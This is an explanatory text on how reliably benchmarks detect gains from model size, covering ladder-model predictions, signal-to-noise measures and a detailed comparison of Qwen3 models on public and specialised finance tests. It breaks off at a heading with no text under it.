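A score can be erratic on single questions but predictable over a whole benchmark. At the end of 2024, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted the accuracy of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from a "ladder" of smaller ones. The ladder had four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained for four different lengths. All 16 models had the same architecture and data mixture as the two larger models. Training the ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the larger models.

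The prediction has two parts. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the first part estimates the loss on the correct answers (how improbable the model finds them):

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The second part converts this loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve that flattens near the floor and the ceiling:

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

All the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each benchmark. On four of eight benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible ending for a short description), the predictions for both targets were within 2 points of the true accuracy. Across all eight, the average error was about 4 points. On ARC-Challenge, the predictions were off by about 17 percent of the true score. Predicting accuracy directly from N and D gave average errors above 30 points. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues'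 finding that the relationship with scale is strongest for measures that don't take the wrong options into account.

Bhagia and colleagues also found that benchmarks with unstable scores were harder to predict. They measured how much the loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of one ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in predicted accuracy.

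The question format also affected whether gains were visible. Scoring each option as a continuation shows gains across a wide range of model sizes, but models need several billion parameters before they can pick from listed options at all. The same questions would therefore give small models a rising curve in the first format and a flat one in the second.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used a much broader but less controlled approach. They collected results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and asked how well the best models perform at a given amount of pretraining compute. They defined "best" as the 98th percentile so that a single outlier wouldn't set the standard. For example, one tuned version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 48 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the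 next best version scored 8 percent.

The 98th-percentile score of post-trained models rose fairly steadily with compute. Among base models, larger ones scored below smaller ones much more often. This contrast probably overstates how reliably post-trained models improve with compute, because a 98th percentile taken over many tuned versions evens out much of the luck in individual scores, while each base model has only one score. Anyone comparing one released model per size also has only one score for each, so luck affects that comparison as it does the base models.

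Two benchmarks can respond very differently to size, as the estimates for models with 13 billion parameters show. The attainable score in the most recent period was 94 percent on the hard mathematics problems and 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, size had a larger effect on mathematics (0.76 per unit of log size, against 0.47 on MMLU-Pro). But if the logarithm is natural, doubling the parameters from 13 billion would add only about 2 points in mathematics, where scores are near the ceiling, and about 8 on MMLU-Pro. Release date can clearly matter far more than size, since the attainable mathematics score for models of the same size was about 3 percent at the start of the period.

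### DataDecide

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, varied the training data as well as the model size to test whether developers can use small models to choose between training corpora. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds for each combination. A full run used 100 training tokens per parameter, but most of the repeat runs below the largest size stopped a quarter of the way through.

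Their main measure is *decision accuracy*, the share of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 corpora in which the corpus that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. Results for the 1-billion-parameter models were averaged over three seeds. Ranking the corpora with 150-million-parameter models gave the right order for about 80 percent of pairs (a Kendall's τ of 0.6), using roughly 2 percent of the compute. Guessing would be right half the time. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the compute they used than ranking models of one size.

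The benchmarks differed widely in how much compute they needed to rank the corpora. ARC-Easy, the easier set of science questions, ranked them fairly reliably with a hundred-thousandth of the full compute. BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, was little better than guessing until the models were nearly as large and as fully trained as the targets. Magnusson and colleagues give two reasons why some benchmarks do well. MMLU scores varied very little between repeated runs with the same corpus. ARC-Easy scores varied more between runs, but they also differed more between corpora.

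The three seeds also help judge ordinary size comparisons. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points for some corpora. If two models each vary that much, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a 3-point step in a scaling curve could easily come from one lucky or unlucky training run. Adding more questions to the benchmark would not fully solve this, because a lucky run may produce a smaller model that really is better than the larger one, and the benchmark would then be correct to score it higher.

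### Signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, combined the two reasons into a single number for each of 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Their detailed list of models adds up to 465, although the abstract gives 375. The list includes 225 models from DataDecide, 25 ladder models and their two larger target models, and 73 base models from other developers. Another 20 models have 1 billion parameters and differ only in starting parameters or data order. The remaining 120 are late checkpoints of four OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI.

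*Signal* is the spread of scores among models trained with similar amounts of compute:

signal = (highest score − lowest score)/mean score

*Noise* is how much one model's score moves about at the end of its training. If m₁ to mₙ are the scores of the last n checkpoints and m̄ is their mean, then

noise = √(Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²/(n − 1))/m̄

The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the signal divided by the noise. For a 1-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, accuracy ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. Comparing checkpoints takes less compute than repeating training runs and is apparently a good substitute, since benchmarks with noisier scores across final checkpoints also varied more between runs with different starting parameters (R² = 0.82) and different data orders (R² = 0.86).

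The ratio predicted decision accuracy well, with a correlation of R = 0.791 across benchmarks, accounting for about 63 percent of the variation. Signal alone and noise alone both predicted it poorly, because a 3-point spread is plenty if scores vary by a tenth of a point but useless if they vary by two. The researchers tried more than 20 measures of spread and kept the one that predicted decision accuracy best, which slightly inflates the correlation. But the relative standard deviation did almost exactly as well, so the choice of measure made little difference.

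In a separate test, Heineman and colleagues used ladder models to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. Prediction errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where scores varied more across the large model's final checkpoints (R = 0.653). If a score moves by 2 points from one checkpoint to the next, a prediction within half a point of the final checkpoint's score is partly luck.

A benchmark with a high signal-to-noise ratio may still fail to distinguish some pairs of models, because the signal is the difference between the best and worst scores. For the 25 DataDecide models with 1 billion parameters, MMLU had a ratio of 9.8. If those models' scores were evenly spaced, neighbouring scores would differ by only 0.4 standard deviations of the noise.

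The ratio also depends on the models. At larger scales, Heineman and colleagues had no set of models trained on different corpora, so they measured signal across at least eight open-weight base models with compute within 10 percent of an OLMo 2 model's. Some of their results are below. SocialIQA asks about everyday social situations, Minerva MATH contains competition problems, and MBPP contains short programming tasks.

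| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| SocialIQA | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.3 | 17.4 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Minerva MATH | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| MBPP | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

HellaSwag's noise stayed low, but the spread between models shrank from 18 percent of the mean score to 3 percent, as we would expect when scores are near the maximum. The mathematics and programming tests were too hard or too erratic for the smallest models and became useful at 7 billion parameters. With so few models at each scale, one unusually good or bad model can change the ratio a lot, so the small fluctuations in the table probably mean little.

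### Three ways to improve the ratio

Heineman and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to drop the parts of a benchmark with the lowest ratios. Keeping only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Keeping only the top six topics in a set of questions they had generated with a language model raised it by 5 points.

They suggest that a low ratio may also point to flawed questions. An earlier audit found 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5 percent of their questions, and ten of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. But about seven would be there by chance, so this is weak evidence. Dropping 41 subjects also changes what MMLU covers. That may be fine for a developer choosing between corpora, but it would be a serious loss in a test of professional knowledge.

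Adding questions helped less than expected. A sample of 1,000 ARC-Easy questions gave better decision accuracy than the whole of MMLU, which is more than ten times as large. The generated benchmark had about 33,000 questions, but its scores were still the noisiest from checkpoint to checkpoint. More questions reduce the standard error, but not the noise caused by the model changing during training.

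The second remedy was to average each model's score over its last few checkpoints. When 60-million-parameter models were used to predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models, this raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9 to 71.3 percent. Accuracy changed by less than a point on most individual benchmarks and fell slightly on a few. Averaging the ladder models' checkpoints reduced prediction error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.

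Changing the scoring rule to *bits per byte* made the biggest difference. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. It is close to stage 1 of the calculation that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed, so wrong options don't affect it. The ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K. Decision accuracy from 150 million to 1 billion parameters improved on 90 percent of the benchmarks, and prediction error fell on 73 percent. Some benchmarks did much worse, including SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, where prediction error rose from 7.6 to 27.8 percent.

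Bits per byte measures how much probability a model assigns to the reference answer, which is different from answering correctly. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same scoring rule for small and large models, so part of the improvement may only show that small models' bits per byte predicts large models' bits per byte. DataDecide provides more convincing evidence because Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by the probability of the correct answer and used those scores to predict which large models would have higher accuracy. Decision accuracy rose from about chance to 80 percent on MBPP and HumanEval but stayed near chance on two mathematics benchmarks.

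### Sensitivity to data and sensitivity to size

In the main experiment, all the models that determine a benchmark's signal have the same size and differ in their training data. The ratio therefore shows how well the benchmark detects differences in data quality. A size series shows how well it detects gains from size, and a benchmark could do well on one test and badly on the other. Programming problems, for example, should easily separate models that trained on code from models that didn't, but two sizes that trained on the same code might still get similar scores.

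DataDecide also has no order of capability known in advance. It aims to predict how the large models rank on the same benchmark. If a benchmark favours models trained on corpora that happen to contain many exercises in its format, it may do so at every model size. The benchmark's decision accuracy would then be high, even though the favoured models were no better at anything else.

The same models could be used to test whether a benchmark detects differences in size, since each of the 25 corpora was used to train models of 14 sizes. A benchmark whose scores rose with model size for all 25 would have passed a far stricter test than any single commercial family can offer. Magnusson and colleagues and Heineman and colleagues focused on ranking corpora instead. Eval-Arena, an earlier project that Heineman and colleagues mention, is much closer to the comparison we want because it calculated a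 signal-to-noise ratio from pairs of small and large models, such as two sizes of Llama 3.

### Improvement during training

A model should usually be better later in its training than earlier, so checkpoints from one training run can also be ranked in advance. Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* (2024) uses this ranking to choose benchmarks in nine languages other than English. The team trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, tested them at regular intervals on 185 candidate tasks, and kept 96 of the tasks, which they called FineTasks.

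Their criterion of *monotonicity* uses the Spearman rank correlation between a checkpoint's place in training and its score. A task's correlation had to average at least 0.5 over all the training runs. Scores can fall at many checkpoints and still meet this threshold, so despite its name, the criterion establishes little more than a general upward trend.

Hugging Face also required a signal-to-noise ratio above 20 for most tasks, but defined the ratio differently, as the mean score divided by the standard deviation between seeds. This ratio doesn't measure how far apart the models are. If every model guessed on a four-option test and scored 25 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the ratio would be 25 and the test would meet the requirement. The team avoided this problem by separately requiring scores above chance. They also checked whether the ranking of models stayed similar from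 one checkpoint to the next.

The criteria revealed problems that reading the questions might not have. XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, worked in six of seven languages but failed in Chinese. The team tried four Chinese versions before finding a reliable one, which was the only one written by native speakers rather than machine-translated.

Later checkpoints, like larger models, are not always better. In PolyPythias, accuracy fell between about 10,000 and 100,000 updates at every size except the largest. Van der Wal and colleagues link this to earlier findings that very small models can deteriorate late in training. A benchmark that recorded this fall would score lower on monotonicity even if it measured the models correctly.

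### Small models and base models

The controlled experiments mostly stop at sizes well below those of the models people use. The largest model in PolyPythias has 410 million parameters and the largest in DataDecide has about 1 billion, while Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion. Results for particular benchmarks may not hold for larger models, as HellaSwag's falling ratio shows. The experiments are better evidence about floor effects than about ceiling effects, because very few benchmarks are too easy for a model with 150 million parameters.

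Most of these models are also base models, which matters more for some abilities than others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that base models came close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro but were far behind in mathematics and on IFEval, which tests instruction following. A series of base models might therefore score low at every size on IFEval even if tuned versions of the same models would improve with size. Giving every model the same fine-tuning before the test could reduce this problem, but these experiments generally tested the models without it.

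The best methods here are also the hardest to apply to a commercial family, because developers usually release one finished model at each size. Measuring how much scores vary by chance between training runs requires several runs of the same size, and the substitute that needs less compute requires a series of late checkpoints. Outsiders can still calculate the chance error that comes from the questions, but they have no direct way to tell whether one model in the family benefited from a lucky training run.

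## Qwen3 on public and specialised finance benchmarks

Outsiders can apply the size comparison to a commercial model family even if they have only one finished model at each size. The main example is FINESSE-Bench, which Lime FinTech published in May 2026 as a suite of eight finance tests with 3,993 questions. Stanishevskii and colleagues built it to test whether models that do well on the best-known finance benchmarks also do well on professional exam questions and trading problems. As a further check, they compared how well each kind of test separated four Qwen3 models.

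### The benchmarks and the scoring

The public benchmark group consists of FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-QA, the best-known finance benchmarks. All three draw their questions from companies' financial reports. FinQA asks for calculations, ConvFinQA links such questions into a conversation, and TAT-QA combines tables with text. They were hard when they were new, and *FinQA* (2021) reported that the large models of the time fell far behind human experts.

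The specialised benchmarks are the eight new tests. CFA, CMT and CFTe are professional certificates in finance and technical analysis (forecasting prices from charts and past trading), and "-like" means the questions imitate the exams.

| Test | Group | Questions | Answer format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA-like Level 1 | Exam-like | 1,069 | Multiple choice | Foundations of finance |
| CFA-like Level 2 | Exam-like | 293 | Multiple choice | Linked questions about a shared case |
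| CFA-like Level 3 | Exam-like | 318 | Multiple choice | Portfolio and wealth management |
| CMT-like Level 2 | Exam-like | 251 | Multiple choice | Technical analysis and market statistics |
| VLigaBench-ru | Exam-like | 324 | Number or short answer | Russian-language economics olympiad problems |
| Trading_derivatives | Trading | 544 | Number or short answer | Options, futures and hedging |
| Trading_TA | Trading | 413 | Number or short answer | Applied technical analysis |
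| CFTe-like Level 1 | Trading | 781 | Multiple choice | Basic technical analysis |

Every model received the same prompt for each type of task, with no solved examples. The researchers set the temperature to zero and turned on reasoning mode, with medium effort, where a model supported these settings. GPT-5.2 then compared each response with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong. It graded both the public and the specialised tests, so a difference in scoring rules can't explain why the two groups gave different results. However, the FinQA scores may not be comparable with those that other papers obtained by exact matching.

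Stanishevskii and colleagues built the tests they found more sensitive, and chose which results to print in the paper and which to leave in its online repository. They also grouped the CFTe-like exam with the trading problems. Moving it to the exam-like group would make little difference, since its scores rise with model size, as they do on the other seven tests.

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), other researchers built a test that asks models to find 198 errors in 56 English-language financial documents. It scores them by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-8B by 44.5 to 38.6 with reasoning turned on, and by 23.6 to 17.6 with it off. A 6-point gap on 198 errors could be partly luck, and the public finance benchmarks also detect the gain from 8B to 14B, so the result adds little to the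 case for specialised tests.

### The three scaling curves

These are the four models' scores, in percent:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 85.06 | 86.87 | 86.99 | 86.73 |
| Exam-like | 68.91 | 75.12 | 79.38 | 83.81 |
| Trading | 67.44 | 70.19 | 74.79 | 80.27 |

Qwen3's scores on public benchmarks rise by 1.8 points from the 8B model to the 14B model and then stay level. Across the whole series, scores rise by 14.9 points on exam-like tasks and by 12.8 points on trading tasks.

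The next table gives each step in percentage points, with its size in standard errors in brackets. The standard errors were calculated for this reference, not taken from the paper, using Wang's rule, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the average of the two scores and N is the number of questions (4,303 for the public group, 2,255 for the exam-like group and 1,738 for the trading group).

| Step | Public | Exam-like | Trading |
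|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 14B | +1.81 (3.4) | +6.21 (6.6) | +2.75 (2.5) |
| 14B to 32B | +0.12 (0.2) | +4.26 (4.8) | +4.60 (4.3) |
| 32B to 235B | −0.26 (−0.5) | +4.43 (5.4) | +5.48 (5.5) |

All six specialised steps exceed two standard errors, but only the first public step does. The first trading step is the least certain of the six. It falls short of the 2.8 standard errors that the simplest correction for nine tests would require, and the unpaired formula would reduce it to about 1.75. The other five specialised steps would exceed 2.8 standard errors even with the unpaired formula.

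The true standard errors are probably larger, because the CFA-like Level 2 questions share cases and the ConvFinQA questions share conversations. But shared cases would have to multiply the variance by about six before the difference between 14B and 32B on the exam-like questions fell below the usual significance threshold.

The public group has the most questions, so a small sample can't explain its flat curve. Its standard error is about half a point, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true step of 1.4 points. From 14B to 235B, the public score fell by 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about one point. Over the same range, exam-like scores rose by 8.7 points and trading scores by 10.1.

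The contrast also appears in the individual tests. Scores on all eight specialised tests rise with each increase in model size, but only ten of the 24 gains exceed two standard errors, because most of the tests are small. On Trading_TA, for example, no two neighbouring sizes differ by more than two standard errors.

Among the public tests, only ConvFinQA has scores that rise with every increase in model size, from 84.3 to 86.6, 86.8 and 87.4 percent. The last two increases total less than one standard error. If the three largest models were equally good at these tests and the smallest was clearly worse, each public test would still have a 1 in 6 chance of showing a rise at every step, and at least one of the three would do so about 42 percent of the time. The steady rise on ConvFinQA is therefore weak evidence of any improvement beyond 14B.

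Answer format doesn't explain the contrast either. About two thirds of the specialised questions are multiple choice, but scores on the other third rose even more, from 61 percent for the smallest model to 78 percent for the largest.

### Whether the public tests have reached their ceiling

The public scores start higher, which leaves less room for improvement. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), adjust for this by counting a rise from 95 to 97 percent as larger than a rise from 50 to 52. From 8B to 235B, the gain in log-odds is 0.14 on the public tests, 0.85 on the exam-like tests and 0.68 on the trading tests. If the gain on the public tests had been 0.85, the largest model would have scored 93 percent on those tests instead of 86.7.

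This calculation assumes that a perfect model would score 100 percent, which may be false if some questions have wrong reference answers. With a lower ceiling c, the formula becomes ln(p/(c − p)). About 4 percent of the public questions were solved by none of the tested models, and lowering the ceiling to 96 percent to allow for them raises the public gain only to 0.18. The ceiling can hardly be below 90.7 percent, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached that score, and even a ceiling of 90.7 percent gives a gain of 0.37. A ceiling may well reduce the measured gain on the public tests, but the specialised gains would still be much larger.

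The public tests can still separate some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.9 points above the largest Qwen3 model (about eight standard errors) and 2.4 points above the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 (about five). It would therefore be too strong to call the public tests saturated, although they fail to separate the three larger Qwen3 models.

### How many questions separate models

Stanishevskii and colleagues also counted how many models answered each question correctly, out of the 43 to 58 they ran on each test. The table shows the share of questions solved by all models, by none, and by between 10 and 90 percent of them. The last column gives the rise in score from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-235B, in percentage points.

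| Test | All models | No model | 10–90 percent of models | Rise, 8B to 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 22.4% | 9.3% | 24.2% | 1.8 |
| ConvFinQA | 34.6% | 3.1% | 18.4% | 3.1 |
| TAT-QA | 45.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| CFA-like Level 1 | 13.1% | 0.9% | 57.0% | 9.8 |
| CFA-like Level 2 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 81.2% | 29.7 |
| CFA-like Level 3 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 81.1% | 21.4 |
| CMT-like Level 2 | 17.5% | 1.6% | 48.2% | 10.0 |
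| VLigaBench-ru | 4.9% | 4.6% | 67.0% | 15.7 |
| Trading_derivatives | 5.3% | 2.8% | 70.4% | 21.3 |
| Trading_TA | 21.3% | 4.8% | 44.6% | 10.4 |
| CFTe-like Level 1 | 21.1% | 0.9% | 46.6% | 8.2 |

Tests with more questions in the middle band generally show larger gains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eleven tests. The public group is the largest but has the fewest questions in this band, about 760, compared with 1,440 in the exam-like group and 930 in the trading group. Nearly half of the questions in TAT-QA can't separate any of the tested models.

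By a rough calculation, the difficulty profiles could explain much of the contrast, but not all of it. The largest Qwen3 model answered 72 more public questions correctly than the smallest, 336 more exam-like questions and 223 more trading questions. These gains equal 10 percent of the middle-band questions in the public group, 23 percent in the exam-like group and 24 percent in the trading group. So the two specialised groups look alike once we allow for difficulty, but the public group still shows less than half as much improvement. The exam-like gain in accuracy was about nine times the public gain. Difficulty accounts for a factor of about 3.6, which leaves a factor of 2.5. These factors are approximate because some of the extra correct answers will have come from outside the middle band.

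Having many middle-band questions doesn't guarantee that a test ranks models correctly. On CFA-like Level 1, GPT-5.4 scored 73 percent, below both the older GPT-5.2 (87 percent) and Qwen3-8B (77 percent). The test separated these models easily but probably put them in the wrong order, since it seems very unlikely that GPT-5.4 knows less introductory finance than a model with 8 billion parameters. A problem with GPT-5.4's settings or the form of its answers is a more plausible explanation for its low score, though the paper doesn't investigate this.

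### Wrong answer keys

Every model fails the same 9.3 percent of FinQA, or about 107 questions. Some of these may be very hard, and others may have wrong reference answers.

If a share w of the reference answers is wrong and every model loses the point on those questions, an improvement on the remaining questions is multiplied by 1 − w in the overall score. With w at 7 percent, a 10-point improvement would appear as 9.3 points, and that loss is far too small to flatten a curve.

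Wrong keys reduce the measured gap between models more when they match a mistake that weaker models tend to make, because a better model's correct answers are then marked wrong. Suppose a small model matches 40 percent of the wrong keys and a large one only 10 percent. With the same 7 percent of keys wrong, this would take 2.1 points off the gap. If the large model were 4 points better on the questions with correct keys, the gap in overall scores would be only 1.6 points.

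Several groups have found faults in these benchmarks. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E et al., 2025) gives the most detailed figures, for CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA, two test sets based on FinQA and TAT-QA. It corrected the answers to 55 of 795 CodeFinQA questions (6.9 percent) and reworded another 58 that were ambiguous or impossible to answer, including one about 2018 when the table had no data for that year. In CodeTAT-QA, it corrected 19 of 288 answers (6.6 percent) and reworded nine questions.

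They then compared two DeepSeek models, V3 and the reasoning model R1, before and after the revision. On CodeFinQA, R1 went from 0.9 points behind V3 to 2.0 points ahead. On CodeTAT-QA, its lead grew from 0.3 to 2.1 points. We would expect this change if faulty questions had been hiding R1's advantage, but neither new lead reaches two standard errors.

Tang and colleagues also added instructions on units, signs, percentages and decimal places, and narrowed the permitted error from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. V3's CodeFinQA score rose by nearly 24 points, although they had revised only 14 percent of the questions. Much of the rise must therefore have come from something else, most likely the new instructions, since the narrower permitted error would have lowered scores if anything. Unclear instructions about answer format may be at least as serious a problem as wrong answer keys.

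Another check suggests that far fewer reference answers are wrong. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviewed 100 FinQA answers that its system had got wrong and attributed only 7 percent of the errors to the reference answer or the question. If the same share applied to the Qwen3 models, which miss about 23 percent of FinQA, fewer than 2 percent of all questions would be faulty. The two results are probably closer than they look, because the reviewers counted some disagreements over format and convention as logical errors. In one case, the system had calculated a signed difference where the reference gave an absolute one, and Tang and colleagues might have called that question ambiguous.

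The other reports are harder to use. *TableQAKit* (2023) mentions "many annotation errors" in TAT-QA but gives no count. The errors remained even though, according to *TAT-QA* (2021), about 30 students of finance and related subjects wrote the annotations and two other people checked each one. Aiera, a financial data company, found incorrect calculations in FinQA and kept only 91 questions that it had verified by hand. Those answers may be more reliable, but at 80 percent accuracy, a 91-question test has a standard error of about 4 points, which is too large to separate neighbouring Qwen3 models.

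If the error rate in CodeTAT-QA applies to TAT-QA as a whole, about 6.6 percent of the reference answers are wrong. Yet at least one model is marked correct on 99 percent of the questions. So on some questions with wrong reference answers, either models are giving the same wrong answer or the judge is accepting correct answers that contradict the reference. In the first case, wrong reference answers could cancel real improvements, as in the example above.

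To check this, researchers could rescore the four Qwen3 models on corrected versions of the public tests. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used a less laborious method on its own finance benchmark. Before the full run, the team tested a few models, read every answer the judge had marked wrong, and corrected any faulty reference answers. This method finds reference errors that cause correct answers to be marked wrong, but misses those that cause wrong answers to be marked correct.

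The specialised tests may have wrong answer keys too. Their creators checked the questions by hand only for "basic correctness", and Trading_TA and VLigaBench-ru each have nearly 5 percent of questions that no model solves. Scores on both tests still rise clearly with model size, so a modest number of unsolvable questions doesn't by itself prevent a test from showing gains.

### Contamination

Leaked test questions could flatten the public curve if models of every size had memorised the answers, but this is unlikely to be the main reason it is flat. The Qwen3 models still miss more than a fifth of FinQA. If they had memorised the whole test, they would also reproduce the wrong answers in its key, yet none of 53 models gives the reference answer on 107 of the questions.

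Leaked questions could also make a curve steeper, because larger models often memorise more. This matters for the specialised tests, whose questions came from public websites, educational materials and practice exams. Stanishevskii and colleagues did not fully record where each question came from and acknowledge that some may have been in the models' training data.

Qwen3 models have memorised questions from at least one well-known mathematics test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models by giving them the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question and asking them to continue. Qwen3's base models reproduced the rest exactly for 21.8 percent of the questions at 4 billion parameters, 32.0 percent at 8 billion and 43.6 percent at 14 billion. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, none of them completed any questions.

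The post-trained versions, which are closer to the models in the finance comparison, completed only 5.2, 5.8 and 7.4 percent of the MATH-500 questions. These lower figures are only partly reassuring, because post-training may have made the models less likely to recite text that they still have memorised.

A controlled experiment shows that larger models can memorise more of a test even when every model sees the same number of copies. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-architecture models with 34 to 344 million parameters and added between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test to the training data. Larger models benefited more at every level of contamination. Accuracy hardly changed with ten copies or fewer but jumped at around 100. The benefit vanished when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them.

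It is unclear how far this applies to Qwen3. In the same experiment, further training on fresh text weakened the effect of the leaked questions, more readily in the larger of the models compared. Commercial models train on far more than the 20 tokens per parameter used in the main experiment.

FinQA and TAT-QA have been public since 2021, so we expect them to be at least as exposed to leaks as a scattered collection of practice questions. If leaks alone made curves steep, the public curve should be steep too. This argument is limited because the public tests have few questions left on which memorisation could make a difference. Some of the specialised gains may come from memorisation, and rewording the questions would be a good way to find out how much.

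Fin-R1, a small finance model, may owe its public scores to training on the test task rather than to leaked questions. Its training data included 2,948 examples from FinQA and 7,629 from ConvFinQA, according to *Fin-R1* (2025). In the FINESSE-Bench results, Fin-R1 scored 0.6 points above Qwen3-8B on the public tests but 12 points below it on the exam-like tests and 15 below on the trading tests. It also scored almost the same as DeepSeek-R1 on the public tests but 26 points below it on both specialised groups. The public tests alone would have been very misleading about Fin-R1's ability in finance.

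### The same four models on both groups

The same four models took every test in the finance comparison, so a fault in the series can explain the contrast between the public and specialised tests only if it affects the two groups differently. If Qwen3-32B were a poor model for its size, for example, it should have done badly on the specialised tests as well.

The largest model differs from the others in version as well as size. The smaller three come from the original Qwen3 release, while "2507" marks a later update. AIMultiple's *Benchmark of 90+ LLMs in Finance* tested both versions of the 235-billion-parameter model on the 238 hardest FinanceReasoning questions. The original scored 62.6 percent and the update 75.6 percent. The original also produced more text, so its lower score probably wasn't due to answering without reasoning. AIMultiple is an industry analyst and gives little detail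 about its method, but a 13-point gap between models of the same size is a strong reason not to attribute all of the largest model's gain over the next smaller one to size.

Leaving out the largest model makes the contrast smaller but doesn't remove it. From 8B to 32B, the gain in log-odds is 0.16 on the public tests, 0.55 on the exam-like tests and 0.36 on the trading tests. The comparison between 14B and 32B is the best evidence because both are dense models from the original release. From 14B to 32B, scores rise by 0.1 points on the public tests and by more than 4 points on each specialised group.

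A more difficult objection is that larger Qwen3 models may know more finance without being better at reading financial reports. The public tests supply the report, and many of their questions require only finding two numbers and doing a short calculation, while an exam question may depend on a rule or formula that the model has to know already. If Qwen3-14B is as good as Qwen3-235B at finding figures in a report and calculating with them, the flat curve on the public tests correctly shows no gain in that skill.

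The distinction isn't clean, since FinQA also requires some knowledge. The FinQA paper attributes roughly two fifths of a sample of 50 errors by a 2021 model to a lack of financial knowledge. But today's models may have learned most of this knowledge, which would also explain why the public tests show less improvement even after we allow for their difficulty profile.

The comparison can't rule out this explanation because it includes no difficult financial report-reading tests whose answers were carefully checked. It does show that the public tests miss improvements in professional finance knowledge and calculation that two other groups of tests detect. This matters to a company choosing a model for such work, whether or not the public tests measure report reading correctly.

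### The Qwen3.5 models

FINESSE-Bench also includes five open models from the next generation, Qwen3.5, but does not analyse them as a size series. The table gives their scores in percent, ordered by total parameters. The 35B model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than either of the two smaller models.

| | 9B | 27B | 35B-A3B | 122B | 397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 87.26 | 87.75 | 87.47 | 87.94 | 87.84 |
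| Exam-like | 76.28 | 84.35 | 83.90 | 85.68 | 84.43 |
| Trading | 72.84 | 80.38 | 78.83 | 82.79 | 83.31 |

The public scores again vary much less than the specialised ones. The five public scores lie within 0.7 points of each other, while the exam-like scores span 9.4 points and the trading scores 10.5. From 9B to 27B, the public score rises by about one standard error, compared with nearly ten on the exam-like tests and more than seven on the trading tests.

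Qwen3.5-9B also scored half a point higher than Qwen3-235B on the public tests, but more than 7 points lower on both groups of specialised tests.

The specialised curves are less regular than Qwen3's. The 397B model scored 1.25 points below the 122B model on the exam-like tests, a gap of about 1.7 standard errors that could be chance. However, the fall comes almost entirely from CFA-like Level 2, where the larger model was 6.5 points behind, and Level 3, where it was 4.7 behind. It was slightly ahead on the CMT-like and Russian-language tests. On Level 2, it also scored below the 27B and 35B models.

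These two tests have by far the longest questions, averaging about 3,000 and 4,000 characters. The researchers ran some models locally and others through an outside provider, so a difference in settings might have affected how the largest model handled long questions. It could also be worse at them regardless of settings.

Beyond 27B, the exam-like tests separate the Qwen3.5 models little better than the public ones do. The 397B model scored only 0.1 points higher than the 27B model on the exam-like tests, and the best score of any model in the published tables is 87.8 percent, so these tests may also be approaching a ceiling. On the trading tests, the 397B model still scored 2.9 points higher than the 27B model, or about three standard errors.

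## Size comparisons on other benchmarks

GPT-5.2 was the only judge model in the finance study and graded every answer, so we can't tell whether another judge would have produced the same scaling curves. *MermaidSeqBench* (Shbita, Ahmed and DeLuca, 2025) used two judges on a series of seven models, and the two sets of scores led to different conclusions about whether models improve at all beyond 7 billion parameters.

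### Two judges, two scaling curves

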